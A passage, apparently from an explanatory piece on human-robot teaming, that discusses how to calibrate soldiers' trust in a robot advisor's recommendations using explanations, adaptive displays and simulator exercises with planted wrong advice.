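| 50% | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| 80% | 6 points | 5 points | 7 points |

A test's published accuracy of 70% or 80% means little without the size of each group. If 80% of the soldiers overtrust the robot, labelling every soldier as overtrusting would be right 80% of the time, so a test has to be more accurate than that to be worth using. Even a mediocre test is better than treating everyone alike when the soldiers are evenly divided.

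A tailored display should also be compared with the best single display. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, giving a short reason for the advice raised the gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice from 39 to 72 points, without sorting people into groups. A tailored display would have to improve on 72 points, and its designers would need to know which people did badly even with a reason.

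A robot could instead adapt to what the operator does. In that experiment, participants who were not shown RoboLeader's reasons accepted 80% of its recommendations, while those who were shown them accepted 67%, which matched its reliability. A robot with data on its own reliability could respond to an unusually high acceptance rate by making its reasons more prominent. It would not need a personality questionnaire, and it could respond to changes in the operator, such as tiredness, that a trait score would miss.

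But acceptance rates vary a good deal by chance. To distinguish reliably between an operator who accepts 80% of recommendations and one who accepts 67%, a robot would need to observe about 90 decisions. At six per mission, that would take 15 missions, and the software may have changed by then. The rate also doesn't measure whether the operator accepts the right recommendations.

On a real mission, the robot cannot measure how often an operator accepts wrong recommendations, because it cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong. In a simulator, an instructor could plant a dozen wrong recommendations among the right ones, which would be roughly enough to distinguish someone who accepts 54% of wrong advice from someone who accepts 19%. The army could then choose each operator's display based on the results, and repeat the exercise to check whether the new display had helped.
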